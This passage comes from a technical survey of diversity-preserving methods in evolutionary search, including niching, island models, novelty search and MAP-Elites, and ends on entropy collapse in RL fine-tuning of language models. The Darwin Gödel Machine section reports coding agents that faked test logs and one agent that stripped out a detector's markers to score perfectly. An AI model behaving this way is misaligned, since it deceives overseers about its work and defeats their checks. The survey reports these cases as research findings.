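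*Theoretical analysis of diversity mechanisms for global exploration* uses a variant that gives the all-ones string a bonus, so that all-zeros is only a local optimum. The all-zeros string is then the simplest form of a near-correct proxy. It scores almost as well as the best solution, and the scores on the way up to it give no sign that the other branch leads higher. Later analyses usually leave the peaks equal and examine whether the population finds both. Sudholt and Squillero point out that an algorithm that finds both would also find the better one if they differed, but Sudholt warns that the proofs for fitness sharing depend on the exact scores.

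All the mechanisms in the table modify the same basic algorithm, which at each step copies a random individual and flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n. The copy replaces one of the lowest-scoring individuals if it scores at least as well. Friedrich and colleagues proved the results for the unmodified algorithm, the two bans on duplicates and crowding. The results for sharing come from Oliveto, Sudholt and Zarges (2019), *On the benefits and risks of using fitness sharing for multimodal optimisation*, and those for clearing come from Covantes Osuna and Sudholt. Sharing and clearing use a radius of n/2, and the distance for sharing is the difference in the number of ones between two individuals.

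| Mechanism | Population size μ | Probability of finding both peaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Grows more slowly than n/log n | Tends to 0, even in n^(n−1) steps |
| No duplicate strings | Grows more slowly than √n | Tends to 0, even in n^(n−2) steps |
| No duplicate scores | At most polynomial in n | Tends to 0, even in 2^(cn) steps |
| Deterministic crowding | At most polynomial in n | At least 1 − 2^(1−μ) |
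| Fitness sharing | 2 | Below 1/2 |
| Fitness sharing | 3 or more | 1 |
| Clearing | At least κn²/4, at most polynomial | 1 |

"Tends to 0" means tends to 0 as n grows, and c is a small positive constant. The successful methods take an expected number of steps that is at most a constant times μ n log n, written O(μ n log n).

**Without any niching mechanism**, the algorithm copies a solution on one peak faster than it finds the other peak. Suppose the all-zeros string has just appeared, and the best individual on the other branch is one bit short of all ones. In one step, the algorithm is about n times as likely to copy the all-zeros string exactly as to fix that last bit, and each copy can be copied in turn. The copies fill a small population before the other branch reaches its peak. After that, only a mutation that flips all n bits at once can produce the all-ones string. With 30 bits,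 its probability is about 10⁻⁴⁴. In Friedrich and colleagues' variant, the whole population ends up on the lower peak with probability at least about one half.

**Banning duplicate strings** fails because near-copies can fill the population just as copies can. There are n different strings with exactly one 1, and all of them score n − 1. These alone can fill a small population with different strings that are all the same kind of solution.

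**Banning duplicate scores** makes the two branches compete directly, because a new individual replaces an existing one with the same score, even one on the other branch. A branch that has reached its peak spreads easily to lower scores, because flipping almost any bit lowers the score by one. The other branch can climb only by flipping one of its few remaining wrong bits, so the leading branch fills the lower scores faster than the other can get past them.

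**Deterministic crowding** avoids this competition. The population behaves as μ separate hill climbers, each equally likely to end at either peak, so they all reach the same one with probability 2 · 2^(−μ). Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2022), in *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation*, calculate that ten individuals have about a 99.8% chance of finding both peaks. But ten separate runs with one individual each would do just as well, and Oliveto and colleagues note that local search with restarts solves TwoMax easily. The theorem is therefore good evidence that competition between branches does harm, but poor evidence that keeping both branches in one population has benefits of its own. If all ten climbers end on the lower peak, crowding gives them no way to reach the higher one.

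**Fitness sharing** can provide a way back, but it needs a third individual. Take 30 bits, a radius of 15, and a population with two all-zeros strings and one string with 10 ones. The third string produces a child with 11 ones, which is closer to the valley and scores 19 instead of 20. The parent has a sharing sum of 2.60, so its shared fitness is 20/2.60 = 7.69. The child is slightly further from the two all-zeros strings, so its sharing sum is only 2.47 and its shared fitness is 19/2.47 = 7.70. The algorithm removes the individual with the lowest shared fitness, which is the parent, even though it scores higher than the child. Repeating this moves the outlier through the valley and up the other side.

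If only one all-zeros string is present, the same calculation gives 8.82 for the parent and 8.64 for the child, so the outlier climbs back towards all-zeros. This is why two individuals usually fail if both start on the same branch, which happens about half the time. They can also fail when they start on opposite branches, if one is so much fitter that its offspring displaces the other. Once both are on the same peak, the expected time to find the other peak is at least of order n^(n/2).

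With **clearing**, individuals cross the valley by a random walk. Two random strings differ in about half their bits, so repeated random mutation carries a cleared individual to a distance of about n/2 from the winner. There it leaves the winner's niche, becomes a winner itself and climbs the other branch. But the winner's offspring keep replacing cleared individuals, and in a small population they do so before any gets far enough, which is why the theorem requires a large one. The required size, κn²/4, is 2,500 individuals for 100 bits and one winner per niche, but 32 were enough in Covantes Osuna and Sudholt's experiments.

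Their experiments also directly test whether clearing keeps both peaks in the population. Setting κ equal to the population size effectively turns clearing off, because every individual can then be a winner. With 30 bits, a radius of 15 and 32 individuals, both peaks survived in 2 of 100 runs with clearing off and in all 100 with κ = 1. A larger population could partly replace clearing. With 1,024 individuals, both peaks survived in 98 of 100 runs even with clearing off.

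In another experiment, the whole population started as copies of the all-zeros string, and clearing still found the all-ones string. "Preserving diversity" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what sharing and clearing do, because they also push individuals into new regions. On TwoMax, that pressure can recover a solution the population has completely lost.

The guarantee for clearing also covers peaks of different heights, but only if the lower peak attracts strings from no further away than n/2. A proxy that is easier to find than the intended behaviour may well attract strings from further away than that. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt call a function with such a lower peak deceptive. They conjecture that moving much further than n/2 from a winner takes exponential time, because random mutation then tends to bring individuals back.

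### When a second solution supplies a missing part

Combining the two TwoMax peaks gives a poor string, but in a tree-colouring problem from Sudholt's survey, an alternative solution can be part of the best one. Each vertex of a binary tree gets one of two colours, and the score is the number of edges whose ends match. Suppose the tree has 31 vertices and each half below the root is a single colour, but the two halves differ. Only one edge is then mismatched, so the colouring scores 29 out of 30, but mutation can repair it only by recolouring at least 15 vertices at once.

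Evolutionary algorithms that only mutate need exponential time on this problem. An algorithm with a population of two, crossover and fitness sharing needs at most O(n³) evaluations in expectation. Sharing pushes the two individuals apart until each is the colour reversal of the other, and crossover can then repair a wrong half of one by copying the corresponding half from the other. The second algorithm adds both crossover and sharing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing. It does prove that a solution one edge short of perfect can be very hard to improve without a different solution to copy from.

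### LOLZ: early choices that become irreversible

Lässig and Sudholt constructed a problem called LOLZ, for leading ones and leading zeros, in which a wrong choice doesn't lower the score at first. In its simplest form, the score is the number of equal bits at the start of the string, so 111010 and 000110 both score 3. Leading zeros count only up to a cap z, while leading ones count along the whole string. Collecting zeros is thus a proxy that scores as well as the intended behaviour, collecting ones, until it reaches z and then falls behind.

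Switching is hard by the time the scores differ. A string with k leading zeros can move to an equally good run of ones only if one mutation flips all k bits. With 100 bits, the chance of flipping one particular bit is 1 in 100, two is 1 in 10,000, and three is 1 in a million. Each further zero makes switching about a hundred times less likely, so there is no single moment at which the choice becomes final.

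The full problem has b blocks, which the algorithm must solve in order, and each requires a new choice between ones and zeros. If a single population is not too large, it drifts to one choice on each block and is right about half the time. Its chance of getting every block right is about 2^(−b), or 1 in 1,024 with ten blocks. Separate runs help little, since the chance that at least one of 64 runs gets all ten right is only about 6%.

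An *island model* does much better. It divides the population into subpopulations, called islands, that evolve separately and occasionally send copies of their best solutions to their neighbours. On each block, about half the islands (say, 32 of 64) settle on zeros and get stuck. The others keep improving, and at the next exchange their solutions can replace those on the stuck islands, so the losses do not multiply from block to block. Lässig and Sudholt proved that a model of this kind finds the optimum in O(n²) generations with a probability very close to 1, whereas both a single population and independent runs almost always fail to find it within n^(z/3) generations.

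Islands should not exchange solutions while ones and zeros still tie, because a zeros solution can then replace a ones solution and the exchange may spread the proxy. After an exchange, the islands need time apart so that mutations can randomise the bits of later blocks separately on each island. The exchange copies those bits too, so otherwise the islands would all make the same next choice.

The proof covers only very long strings. It allows at most n^(1/6)/16 blocks, so even one block requires almost 17 million bits. Lässig and Sudholt studied a graph problem that gives more usable numbers. An algorithm has to find a path that uses each of m edges exactly once. With probability 1/3 it takes an early wrong turn, which raises the expected time from order m³ to order m⁴. If the islands stay separate for at least m³ generations, about log₃ m islands are enough to bring the expected time back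 to order m³. For a thousand edges, that is seven islands. If the islands exchange solutions very often, the first choice made on any island can spread to all the others, and most of the benefit disappears.

### Where the ranking of methods reverses

Choosing a method based on the TwoMax results would be a mistake on BALANCE, a test function that changes over time. To reach the optimum, the algorithm must fill the first half of the string with ones, from left to right. Fitness is easier to gain in the second half, which alternates between rewarding ones and rewarding zeros, switching at fixed intervals. Going too far in either direction leads into a trap that scores higher than the region around it but is cut off from the optimum by a valley of zero fitness.

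According to Sudholt, Pietro Oliveto and Christine Zarges proved that when this function changes slowly, a population of fewer than about √n individuals with no diversity mechanism usually runs into a trap, even if duplicate strings are banned. Deterministic crowding also fails on BALANCE, because each of its independent climbers is very likely to enter a trap and no polynomial number of climbers makes up for that. It succeeded on TwoMax because each climber had an even chance of climbing either peak.

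Banning duplicate scores, which failed on TwoMax for any polynomial population size, solves BALANCE in O(μn³) steps with probability very close to 1. The population eventually holds one individual for every score available in the traps, and the ban then keeps out further trapped individuals, so the rest of the population can keep moving towards the optimum. This needs more than n − 2(√n − 1) individuals, or more than 82 for a string of 100 bits. That size matters when comparing the ban with the plain algorithm, because Oliveto and Zarges proved the plain algorithm's failure only for much smaller populations. Population size does not explain why crowding fails, because the proof of that failure covers large populations too.

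They also tested a population of two that combined sharing with crowding. It succeeds with a probability of at least about one half, but with some fixed probability it never succeeds. In the failed runs, one individual enters a trap and the pressure to be different then drives the other into the opposite trap, leaving two solutions that are as different as possible but both wrong.

### Choosing a distance and a radius

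Sharing and clearing protect only differences that their distance measure detects. On TwoMax, the number of ones in a string determines which branch it is on. If distance is the difference in the number of ones, clearing with a radius of 1 finds both peaks, provided the population is large enough to hold every possible number of ones. If distance is instead the number of differing bits, the same radius only prevents duplicate strings, which fails in small populations. For a less artificial task, the designer would have to know in advance what separates the proxy from the intended behaviour. In CoinRun's training levels, running right and fetching the coin produce almost the same movements, so a distance based on those movements would put both in one niche.

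Sareni and Krähenbühl consider the choice of radius the main flaw of fitness sharing, because choosing it requires knowing how far apart the peaks are, and one radius has to suit all of them. In the example with 20 individuals, a large radius makes the proxy and the intended behaviour reduce each other's shared fitness. An early version of the intended behaviour that scores 0.3 can then survive among proxies scoring 0.9 only if sh between the two is below one third (0.3/0.9). With α = 1, it must be more than two thirds of the radius away from them. The radius σ is too small if 15 proxies each differ from the others by more than σ, because they then count as 15 niches and each keeps its full 0.9.

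A clearing radius that separates the peaks can still make the search slow. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt tested clearing on 100-bit problems with peaks at varying distances, starting every individual on one peak. The search took much longer with a radius of half the distance between the peaks, the smallest that distinguishes them, than with the largest suitable radius. With the smaller radius, the population formed several niches between the peaks and had to jump from one to the next.

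### Too little selection, and too many offspring at once

Protecting weak solutions can also prevent any solution from improving. To avoid losing niches with lower scores, *probabilistic crowding* lets a child replace its parent with probability f(child)/(f(parent) + f(child)). A child that scores 59 then has a 49.6% chance of replacing a parent that scores 60, so selection barely favours the better solution. On TwoMax, the population stays diverse, but Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2018) proved in *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* that its scores almost never get much above those of random strings, even in exponential time.

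Fitness sharing has a different weakness when the algorithm creates many offspring before removing any individuals. It calculates every shared score from the crowded population, so it penalises all members of a large group at once, and selection can then remove the whole group. Removing one individual at a time would avoid this, because each removal reduces the penalty on the group's remaining members.

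Sudholt describes a population that loses its best solutions this way. Two parents on the same peak produce six offspring, four of them exact copies and two with a single wrong bit. With 30 bits, the parents and exact copies each have a shared fitness of 30/7.87 = 3.814, while the two flawed offspring each have 29/7.60 = 3.816. If only the best two survive, every copy of the peak solution disappears, although such a small difference would hardly affect proportional selection.

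Oliveto and colleagues proved that, with fitness sharing, a population of two parents producing two offspring per generation almost always ends up on one TwoMax peak as the problem size n grows. In their experiments, sharing worked when there were fewer than half as many offspring as parents, and almost always failed when there were at least as many offspring as parents. Methods that scale a language model's rewards by how common each answer is resemble fitness sharing, but they adjust probabilities instead of removing individuals, so this result does not directly apply to them. In evolutionary algorithms, an archive can guard against losing a peak.

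## Novelty search and quality-diversity archives

Niching keeps different solutions in a population, but survival within each niche still depends on the score. This goes wrong on a *deceptive* problem, where following the score leads away from the highest-scoring solution. Lehman and Stanley compare deception to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To get free, the person first has to push their fingers further in, which looks like the opposite of progress.

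A *stepping stone* is a solution from which a better one can develop, and it may itself score badly. Training can therefore favour a proxy just because it outscores the stepping stones to the intended behaviour. In the two-legged robot, for example, short gaits outscored clumsy early versions of a steady walk.

### Selecting for novelty

Lehman and Stanley's response was to stop selecting on the score. In *novelty search*, the designer chooses a *behaviour descriptor*, a list of measurements that sums up what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, they used the position where it ended up. Each round of the search then has four steps:

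1. Test the new candidates and record their descriptors.
2. Calculate each candidate's novelty, which is the average distance from its descriptor to the k nearest ones in the current population and an archive of earlier candidates.
3. Add a candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
4. Use the most novel candidates as parents.

As a formula, the novelty of candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

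where μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. A robot that stops in a corner where many others have stopped gets a novelty close to zero, even if the corner is near the goal. A robot that reaches an unvisited part of the maze gets a high novelty, even if it is further away. The algorithm checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to know when to stop.

The experiment compared novelty search with objective search, which scored each robot by how close to the goal it finished. In the harder of the two mazes, dead ends bring the robot near the goal, while the real route first passes through areas with much lower scores. Both methods used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds connections. A third version gave robots random scores.

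| Maze | Novelty search | Objective search | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the hard maze, the objective was no more useful than random scores. Even on the medium maze, objective search tested about 56,000 robots on average before finding a solution, compared with about 18,000 for novelty search.

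NEAT includes a form of fitness sharing, so niching was active in the objective runs that failed. However, it grouped networks by structure, and networks with different structures can steer robots into the same dead end. The experiment is good evidence that structural niching was not enough, but it did not test niching based on where the robots ended up.

Novelty search also did better on the two-legged walking robot. The best controllers it found travelled 4.0 metres on average, against 2.9 metres for objective search, and its best gait covered 13.7 metres, against 6.8. More than 40% of the objective runs got stuck on short gaits, while 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic one. Novelty search rewarded new ways of falling over at first, but it soon exhausted them.

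These results are limited evidence about preserving alternatives. In novelty search, the archive affects the novelty scores, but parents come from the current population, so a behaviour can still disappear once the population has moved on from it. When Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to 250 entries and overwrote the oldest ones, novelty search still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs. Its advantage seems to have come from the constant pressure to explore.

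Novelty search also needs a way to recognise success. In the maze, that was easy, because a robot within five units of the goal counted as a solution. If a proxy behaviour also passed the check, the search would stop at either the proxy or the intended behaviour, whichever it found first.

### Choosing what counts as different

Removing two walls from the hard maze let robots wander into the empty space outside. They could then keep reaching new positions without learning anything about the maze, and novelty search nearly always failed. It works best when the environment limits how many behaviours are possible.

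A long descriptor does not necessarily cause the same problem. Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, giving a descriptor with 400 numbers, and novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. They suggest that NEAT helped by starting with small networks, which can produce only fairly simple behaviour. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, offer another explanation, which is that the robot's earlier positions in that maze correlate strongly with its final one, so the extra numbers add few new distinctions.

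Kistemaker and Whiteson tested this more directly with an artificial problem. A candidate consisted of four points on a 100-by-100 grid, all starting in one corner, and the task was to move the first point to the opposite corner. The other three points were irrelevant. When the descriptor included all four, 29 of 70 runs failed within two million tests because the search kept finding new arrangements of the irrelevant points. With only the first point in the descriptor, runs needed about 63,000 tests on average.

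They then made the descriptor coarser by folding the grid along a diagonal, so each pair of mirrored positions counted as one behaviour. Folding along the diagonal from start to goal cut the average to about 27,000 tests, since mirrored positions were equally good places to continue from. Folding along the other diagonal removed just as many distinctions, but only 6 of 70 runs succeeded, because that fold placed the starting corner on top of the goal corner and reaching the goal therefore counted as the same behaviour as never moving.

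They conclude from this that a descriptor should merge two candidates when their descendants have similar prospects and separate them when the prospects differ. They note that working out those prospects may be as hard as solving the problem itself. Contrary to their expectations, recording only the final position slowed the search in their star-shaped maze, perhaps because many robots took different routes and then got stuck in the same narrow corridors.

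When a proxy is nearly correct, the descriptor most needs to distinguish the proxy from the stepping stones to the intended behaviour. Lehman and Stanley tried using the score as the descriptor, which treats all robots at the same distance from the goal as identical. A robot on the right route then doesn't count as novel if another robot has already reached a dead end at the same distance. With this descriptor, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

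### MAP-Elites

Novelty search keeps no record of which solution of each kind is best. *Quality-diversity* (QD) algorithms do, and the most widely used one is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out in detail. The designer chooses a score and a descriptor with a few features, such as a robot's height and weight. Dividing each feature into intervals produces a grid of cells. The algorithm then works as follows:

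1. Generate some random solutions and place each in the cell that matches its descriptor.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its solution, by mutation or by combining it with another.
3. Test the copy to get its score and descriptor.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the solution already there. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2.

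Unlike in novelty search, the grid is both the archive and the population, so every stored solution can become a parent. If a proxy and an early version of the intended behaviour fall into different cells, the proxy cannot replace the early version, however much higher it scores. The proxy doesn't get more offspring either. With 1,000 filled cells, each supplies 0.1% of the parents.

The drawback of that protection is that the intended behaviour also accounts for only 0.1% of the parents. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of features. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) lists high-dimensional descriptors among the cases that a grid handles badly, along with descriptors whose possible values are unbounded or have gaps.

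An archive does not protect the intended behaviour from a proxy in the same cell, because each cell keeps only the higher-scoring solution. If the two tie, Mouret and Clune's version keeps whichever arrived first, which will often be the proxy, since it is easier to find.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to detect patterns in both halves of an eight-pixel image. The descriptor measured the length of the network's connections and how far the network split into separate modules. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. Its best solution was also better, even though the ordinary algorithm searched only for the best solution. Mouret and Clune described the data as preliminary and planned to redo the experiments. The method has since spread well beyond robotics. *Quality Diversity Algorithms* lists Meta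 and Google among its users. Meta used it to search for adversarial prompts during work on Llama 3, and Google used it in its mathematical discovery system AlphaEvolve.

### How stored solutions become stepping stones

Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen solutions in the final grid. Parents usually came from nearby cells, but over many generations the lineages passed through distant parts of the grid. A search confined to the region where a solution ended up might never have found it.

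Ancestry alone doesn't prove that the detours were necessary, since a more direct route might also have worked. A better test is to compare MAP-Elites with a separate search for each cell. Mouret and Clune report that Nguyen and colleagues did this in 2015 and that MAP-Elites found higher-scoring solutions in each cell. So solutions from one cell do help the search find better ones in others, at least in that task.

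Route planning shows how this can happen. In *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (Dang, Neumann and colleagues, 2024), each archive cell holds the shortest route found so far between one pair of places. Once the cell for A to B contains the shortest possible route, adding one road can produce the shortest route from A to C, which can then be extended to D. The paper uses these extensions to prove that the algorithm's expected running time is at most order n⁴ for n places, and on some maps it does take that long.

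The algorithm can also combine stored routes. If it may join a route from A to B with one from B to C, the worst-case bound falls to order n^3.5 · √(log n). Shortest-route problems suit this method unusually well, though, because every section of a shortest route is also a shortest route, so keeping the best solution in each cell preserves exactly the parts that better solutions need. With gaits or computer programs, the useful part might come from a solution that scores badly in its cell, which MAP-Elites would discard.

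### What the theorems prove

*Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) studies MAP-Elites on strings of n bits, with one cell for each possible number of ones. It proves that the algorithm fills every cell in O(n² log n) expected steps, whatever the scoring rule. To get from seven ones to six, the algorithm only has to pick the cell for seven ones and flip one of the ones to zero. If the cell for six ones is empty, the algorithm stores the new string there even if its score is lower.

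If the score depends only on the number of ones, filling every cell also finds the best solution. This is true of TwoMax, on which several of the niching methods failed, and even of Trap functions, where following increases in the score leads directly away from the optimum.

The result depends entirely on the descriptor. Swapping the meaning of zero and one at some positions invalidates the proof, although the problem is otherwise the same. With 30 bits, the middle cell covers about 155 million strings. If the score is misleading within that cell, MAP-Elites can get stuck there like any other hill climber.

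Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, asked whether MAP-Elites can beat an ordinary evolutionary algorithm at finding a single good solution. The ordinary algorithm used the same mutations and had as many members in its population as MAP-Elites had cells, but each new solution competed with the worst member of the whole population. They studied two classes of NP-hard problems, for which no known algorithm finds the exact optimum efficiently in every case. The usual measure for such problems is the *approximation ratio*, which compares the solution found with the best possible one.

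In the first class, the task is to choose at most k items from n when each extra item tends to add less value than the one before. With the number of chosen items as the descriptor, MAP-Elites needs O(n²(log n + k)) expected steps to reach a value of at least

(1 − e^(−γ)) × the best possible value

where γ is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the problem follows the rule of diminishing returns. When it follows the rule exactly, γ is 1 and the guarantee is about 63%. No algorithm that runs in polynomial time can guarantee a better ratio for the whole class.

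The second class is *set cover*, which asks for the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain all m elements. The descriptor is the number of elements covered. In expected polynomial time, MAP-Elites finds a solution whose weight is at most (ln m + 1) times the minimum. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on that ratio by more than a constant factor. For both classes, Qian and colleagues constructed cases in which the ordinary algorithm needs exponential expected time to get past a poor solution.

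Their set-cover case contains something close to a proxy. Suppose there are 29 elements and 30 sets. One set contains every element but costs 2³⁰, about a billion. The other 29 each contain a different element and cost 1, so the best solution costs 29. The score penalises a missing element more than any cost, so the expensive set on its own beats every incomplete collection of cheap ones. Improving on it takes a single mutation that removes the expensive set and adds all 29 cheap ones, flipping all 30 bits at once.

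MAP-Elites avoids this trap by building up the cheap solution in other cells. One cell holds a cheap set that covers one element, the next holds two cheap sets that cover two elements, and so on. Once the cheap sets cover every element, they replace the billion-cost solution in the last cell.

The exponential *expected* time doesn't by itself establish that a typical run gets stuck. The proof considers a starting population that is extremely unlikely but takes so long to escape that a few such runs can dominate the average.

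In the set-cover case, however, typical runs should get stuck too. About half of the random starting solutions contain the expensive set, and these solutions quickly displace the incomplete ones. Selection then removes the cheap sets from them, because those sets add cost without covering anything new.

The constructed case for the first class is less relevant to proxies. Its random starting solutions contain about half of the items, the limit is about a third, and every solution over the limit scores −1. Removing items therefore doesn't raise the ordinary algorithm's score until a solution is within the limit. MAP-Elites does better partly because it fills empty cells regardless of score, an advantage that has little to do with preventing one solution from crowding out another.

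Both positive proofs also follow the steps of a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the item with the best immediate return and achieves the same guarantees, so MAP-Elites did not find a route that simpler methods miss. The theorems do show that competition across the whole population can eliminate a route that competition within cells preserves.

### Descriptors that are unrelated to quality

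The descriptors in these proofs all measure progress towards a solution. In *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015) called this relationship between descriptor and score *alignment* and found that it affects how well different QD algorithms perform. In a maze, the robot's final position is an aligned descriptor, because exploring all positions eventually leads to the goal. The direction the robot faces would be unaligned, because an archive could contain robots facing every way, all in the same dead end.

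QD users often choose unaligned descriptors on purpose because the descriptor itself interests them, as when someone wants fast robots of every height. But a follow-up study, *An Extended Study Of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, found that algorithms driven by an unaligned descriptor miss the best solutions when a maze is deceptive enough. Using several descriptors at once overcame the problem.

This weakens the general claim that diversity protects the intended behaviour. Diversity in an arbitrary feature may preserve many versions of the proxy. As when choosing a niching distance, the designer needs some idea of the intended behaviour in advance, and here also some idea of how it might develop.

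### Reusing an archive after conditions change

Most of these experiments keep the task fixed. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals*, tested how useful an archive is after something changes. They wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, such as losing a leg, without diagnosing what had broken.

Before any damage, MAP-Elites ran on a simulation of the intact robot. The score was walking speed, and the descriptor was the fraction of time each leg touched the ground. With five intervals for each of the six legs, the grid had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 of them with different gaits. Many were slower than the best gait, so a search for speed alone would not have favoured them.

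After the damage, the robot searched the archive by trial and error:

1. It tried the gait with the highest predicted speed and measured how fast it actually walked.
2. It updated the predictions for that gait and for similar ones. If a gait that relied on a broken leg failed, the predictions for other gaits that used the same leg fell too.
3. It repeated this until a tested gait was at least 90% as fast as the best prediction for any other gait.

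The robot usually found a working gait in less than two minutes. When the researchers removed the archive and searched the gait controller's 36 parameters directly, the robot did much worse with the same number of trials. Preserving alternatives therefore made a good behaviour reachable in a number of trials that was otherwise too small.

The goal stayed the same, since the robot had to walk fast before and after the damage. The damage changed which gaits were fast, so the old behaviours in effect got new scores. It also helped that the robot could measure its speed directly, that the descriptor matched the kind of damage, and that the simulation had already tested millions of gaits. Choosing a descriptor is harder when the designer doesn't know what will change.

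The benefit may also be smaller if only a skill carries over from training, rather than a stored set of behaviours. In *Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration*, Velez and Clune (2014) moved networks that had solved the hard maze into a new one. Networks evolved by novelty search explored more of the new maze than random networks did, but they had no significant advantage over networks evolved for the objective that had also solved the first maze.

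### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies an archive to programs that rewrite themselves. Each solution is a coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and the code that gives the model tools and instructions. The system picks an agent from the archive, has it modify its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. New agents that can still edit code join the archive. An agent is more likely to be picked if it scores well or has produced few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

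Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Some of its ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded those ancestors and never produced that agent. Without the archive, the final score was only slightly above the starting score.

That comparison probably exaggerates the value of diversity. In the version without an archive, each new agent modified the most recent one, so a harmful change passed to all later agents. Going back to the best agent so far would have prevented some of the damage and required storing only one extra agent.

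In the same study, agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they had never run, and wrote fake logs of the results. The researchers set the system the task of reducing this behaviour and used a detector's score as the proxy. The detector relied on special markers in the tools' output. One agent removed the code that printed the markers and got a perfect score because the detector had nothing left to detect, but the underlying problem remained.

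The archive could not prevent this, because the agent earned the highest possible score and the selection rule therefore treated it as an excellent parent. The archive did preserve the earlier agents, so the researchers could return to them after looking at the code and seeing what had happened. But those alternatives were of no use until someone noticed the problem and changed the score.

### Two networks with the same output

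An archive stores solutions according to their behaviour. But *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can behave the same way and still differ in what they can easily learn next.

Some small networks draw a picture by calculating the colour of each point from its position. One group of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose images they liked and bred variations of them. Without aiming for a particular picture, visitors arrived over many generations at images such as a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Earlier attempts to evolve the skull by rewarding resemblance to it had produced poor images even after 30,000 generations, because the intermediate images that lead to the skull don't look like skulls.

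Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks by ordinary gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The outputs were almost identical, but the networks responded differently when the researchers varied one connection at a time. In the Picbreeder skull, varying a single connection could open and close the mouth without changing the rest of the face. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the image in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another.

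If this holds more widely, how training reaches a behaviour affects which behaviours it can reach afterwards. Research on *evolvability*, the ability to produce offspring with varied behaviour, suggests something similar. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (Gašperov and Đurasević, 2023) describes earlier findings that novelty search favours solutions whose offspring behave in many different ways.

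The image networks are weak evidence for such a broad claim. The study compares a handful of pictures, and the Picbreeder networks became famous because people liked them and their variations. A random sample of evolved networks might look much less orderly. Besides the diversity of their training, the Picbreeder networks differ from the other group in that people guided their evolution, they started small and grew, and they had no fixed target picture. Any of these differences could explain the result.

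The gradient-trained networks also had no reason to learn a general concept of a face, because each was trained only to reproduce one picture. A large model trained on millions of examples is rewarded for finding structure they share, which may produce a tidier organisation. Changing one connection at a time is also an indirect measure of what a network can learn, because further training would adjust all the connections together. A more convincing test would train both kinds of network on the same new picture and count the steps each needed.

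Even so, the example shows a gap in quality-diversity methods. A descriptor based on output would put both skull networks in the same cell, and MAP-Elites would keep whichever matched the picture slightly better, even if the other were much easier to turn into something new.

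## How RL fine-tuning narrows the solutions of a language model

MAP-Elites stores each solution separately, so improving one leaves the others intact. A language model has a single set of weights, and its alternative solutions exist only as probabilities of producing different answers. Suppose that, of a thousand answers sampled for a geometry problem, 500 solve it with coordinates, 50 solve it with similar triangles and 450 are wrong. When reinforcement learning rewards the correct answers, ten times as many of the rewarded samples use coordinates as use similar triangles, much as a common variant in an evolving population supplies most of the parents.

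### Where the comparison with a population breaks down

The model produces all its answers from the same weights, so updates on problems where the similar-triangles method was no use can make that method rarer, and updates that reward a related method on other problems can make it more common. Separate individuals in a population do not affect one another in this way.

A standard RLVR run also keeps no archive of past answers. GRPO discards each batch after training on it, so once the policy stops producing a method, the run has no stored example of that method.

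A language model also gets its variety differently from an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps making new variants by mutation. The model gets most of its variety before reinforcement learning starts, from pretraining on text by many people who solve problems in many ways. After that, it varies its attempts by picking each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to its probabilities, and an unusual early token can lead to a different solution. If the model becomes nearly certain of every token, it loses both its existing variety and this substitute for mutation.

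### Entropy falls early in training

Researchers usually track this randomness as the average entropy per token, H. With natural logarithms, e^H is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, on about 17,000 problems. Under ordinary GRPO, its entropy fell from about 0.37 to between 0.12 and 0.02, equivalent to a fall from about 1.44 equally likely tokens to between 1.13 and 1.02.

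Average token entropy is low even before RL fine-tuning because most tokens are highly predictable from the text before them. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that set the direction of an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however".

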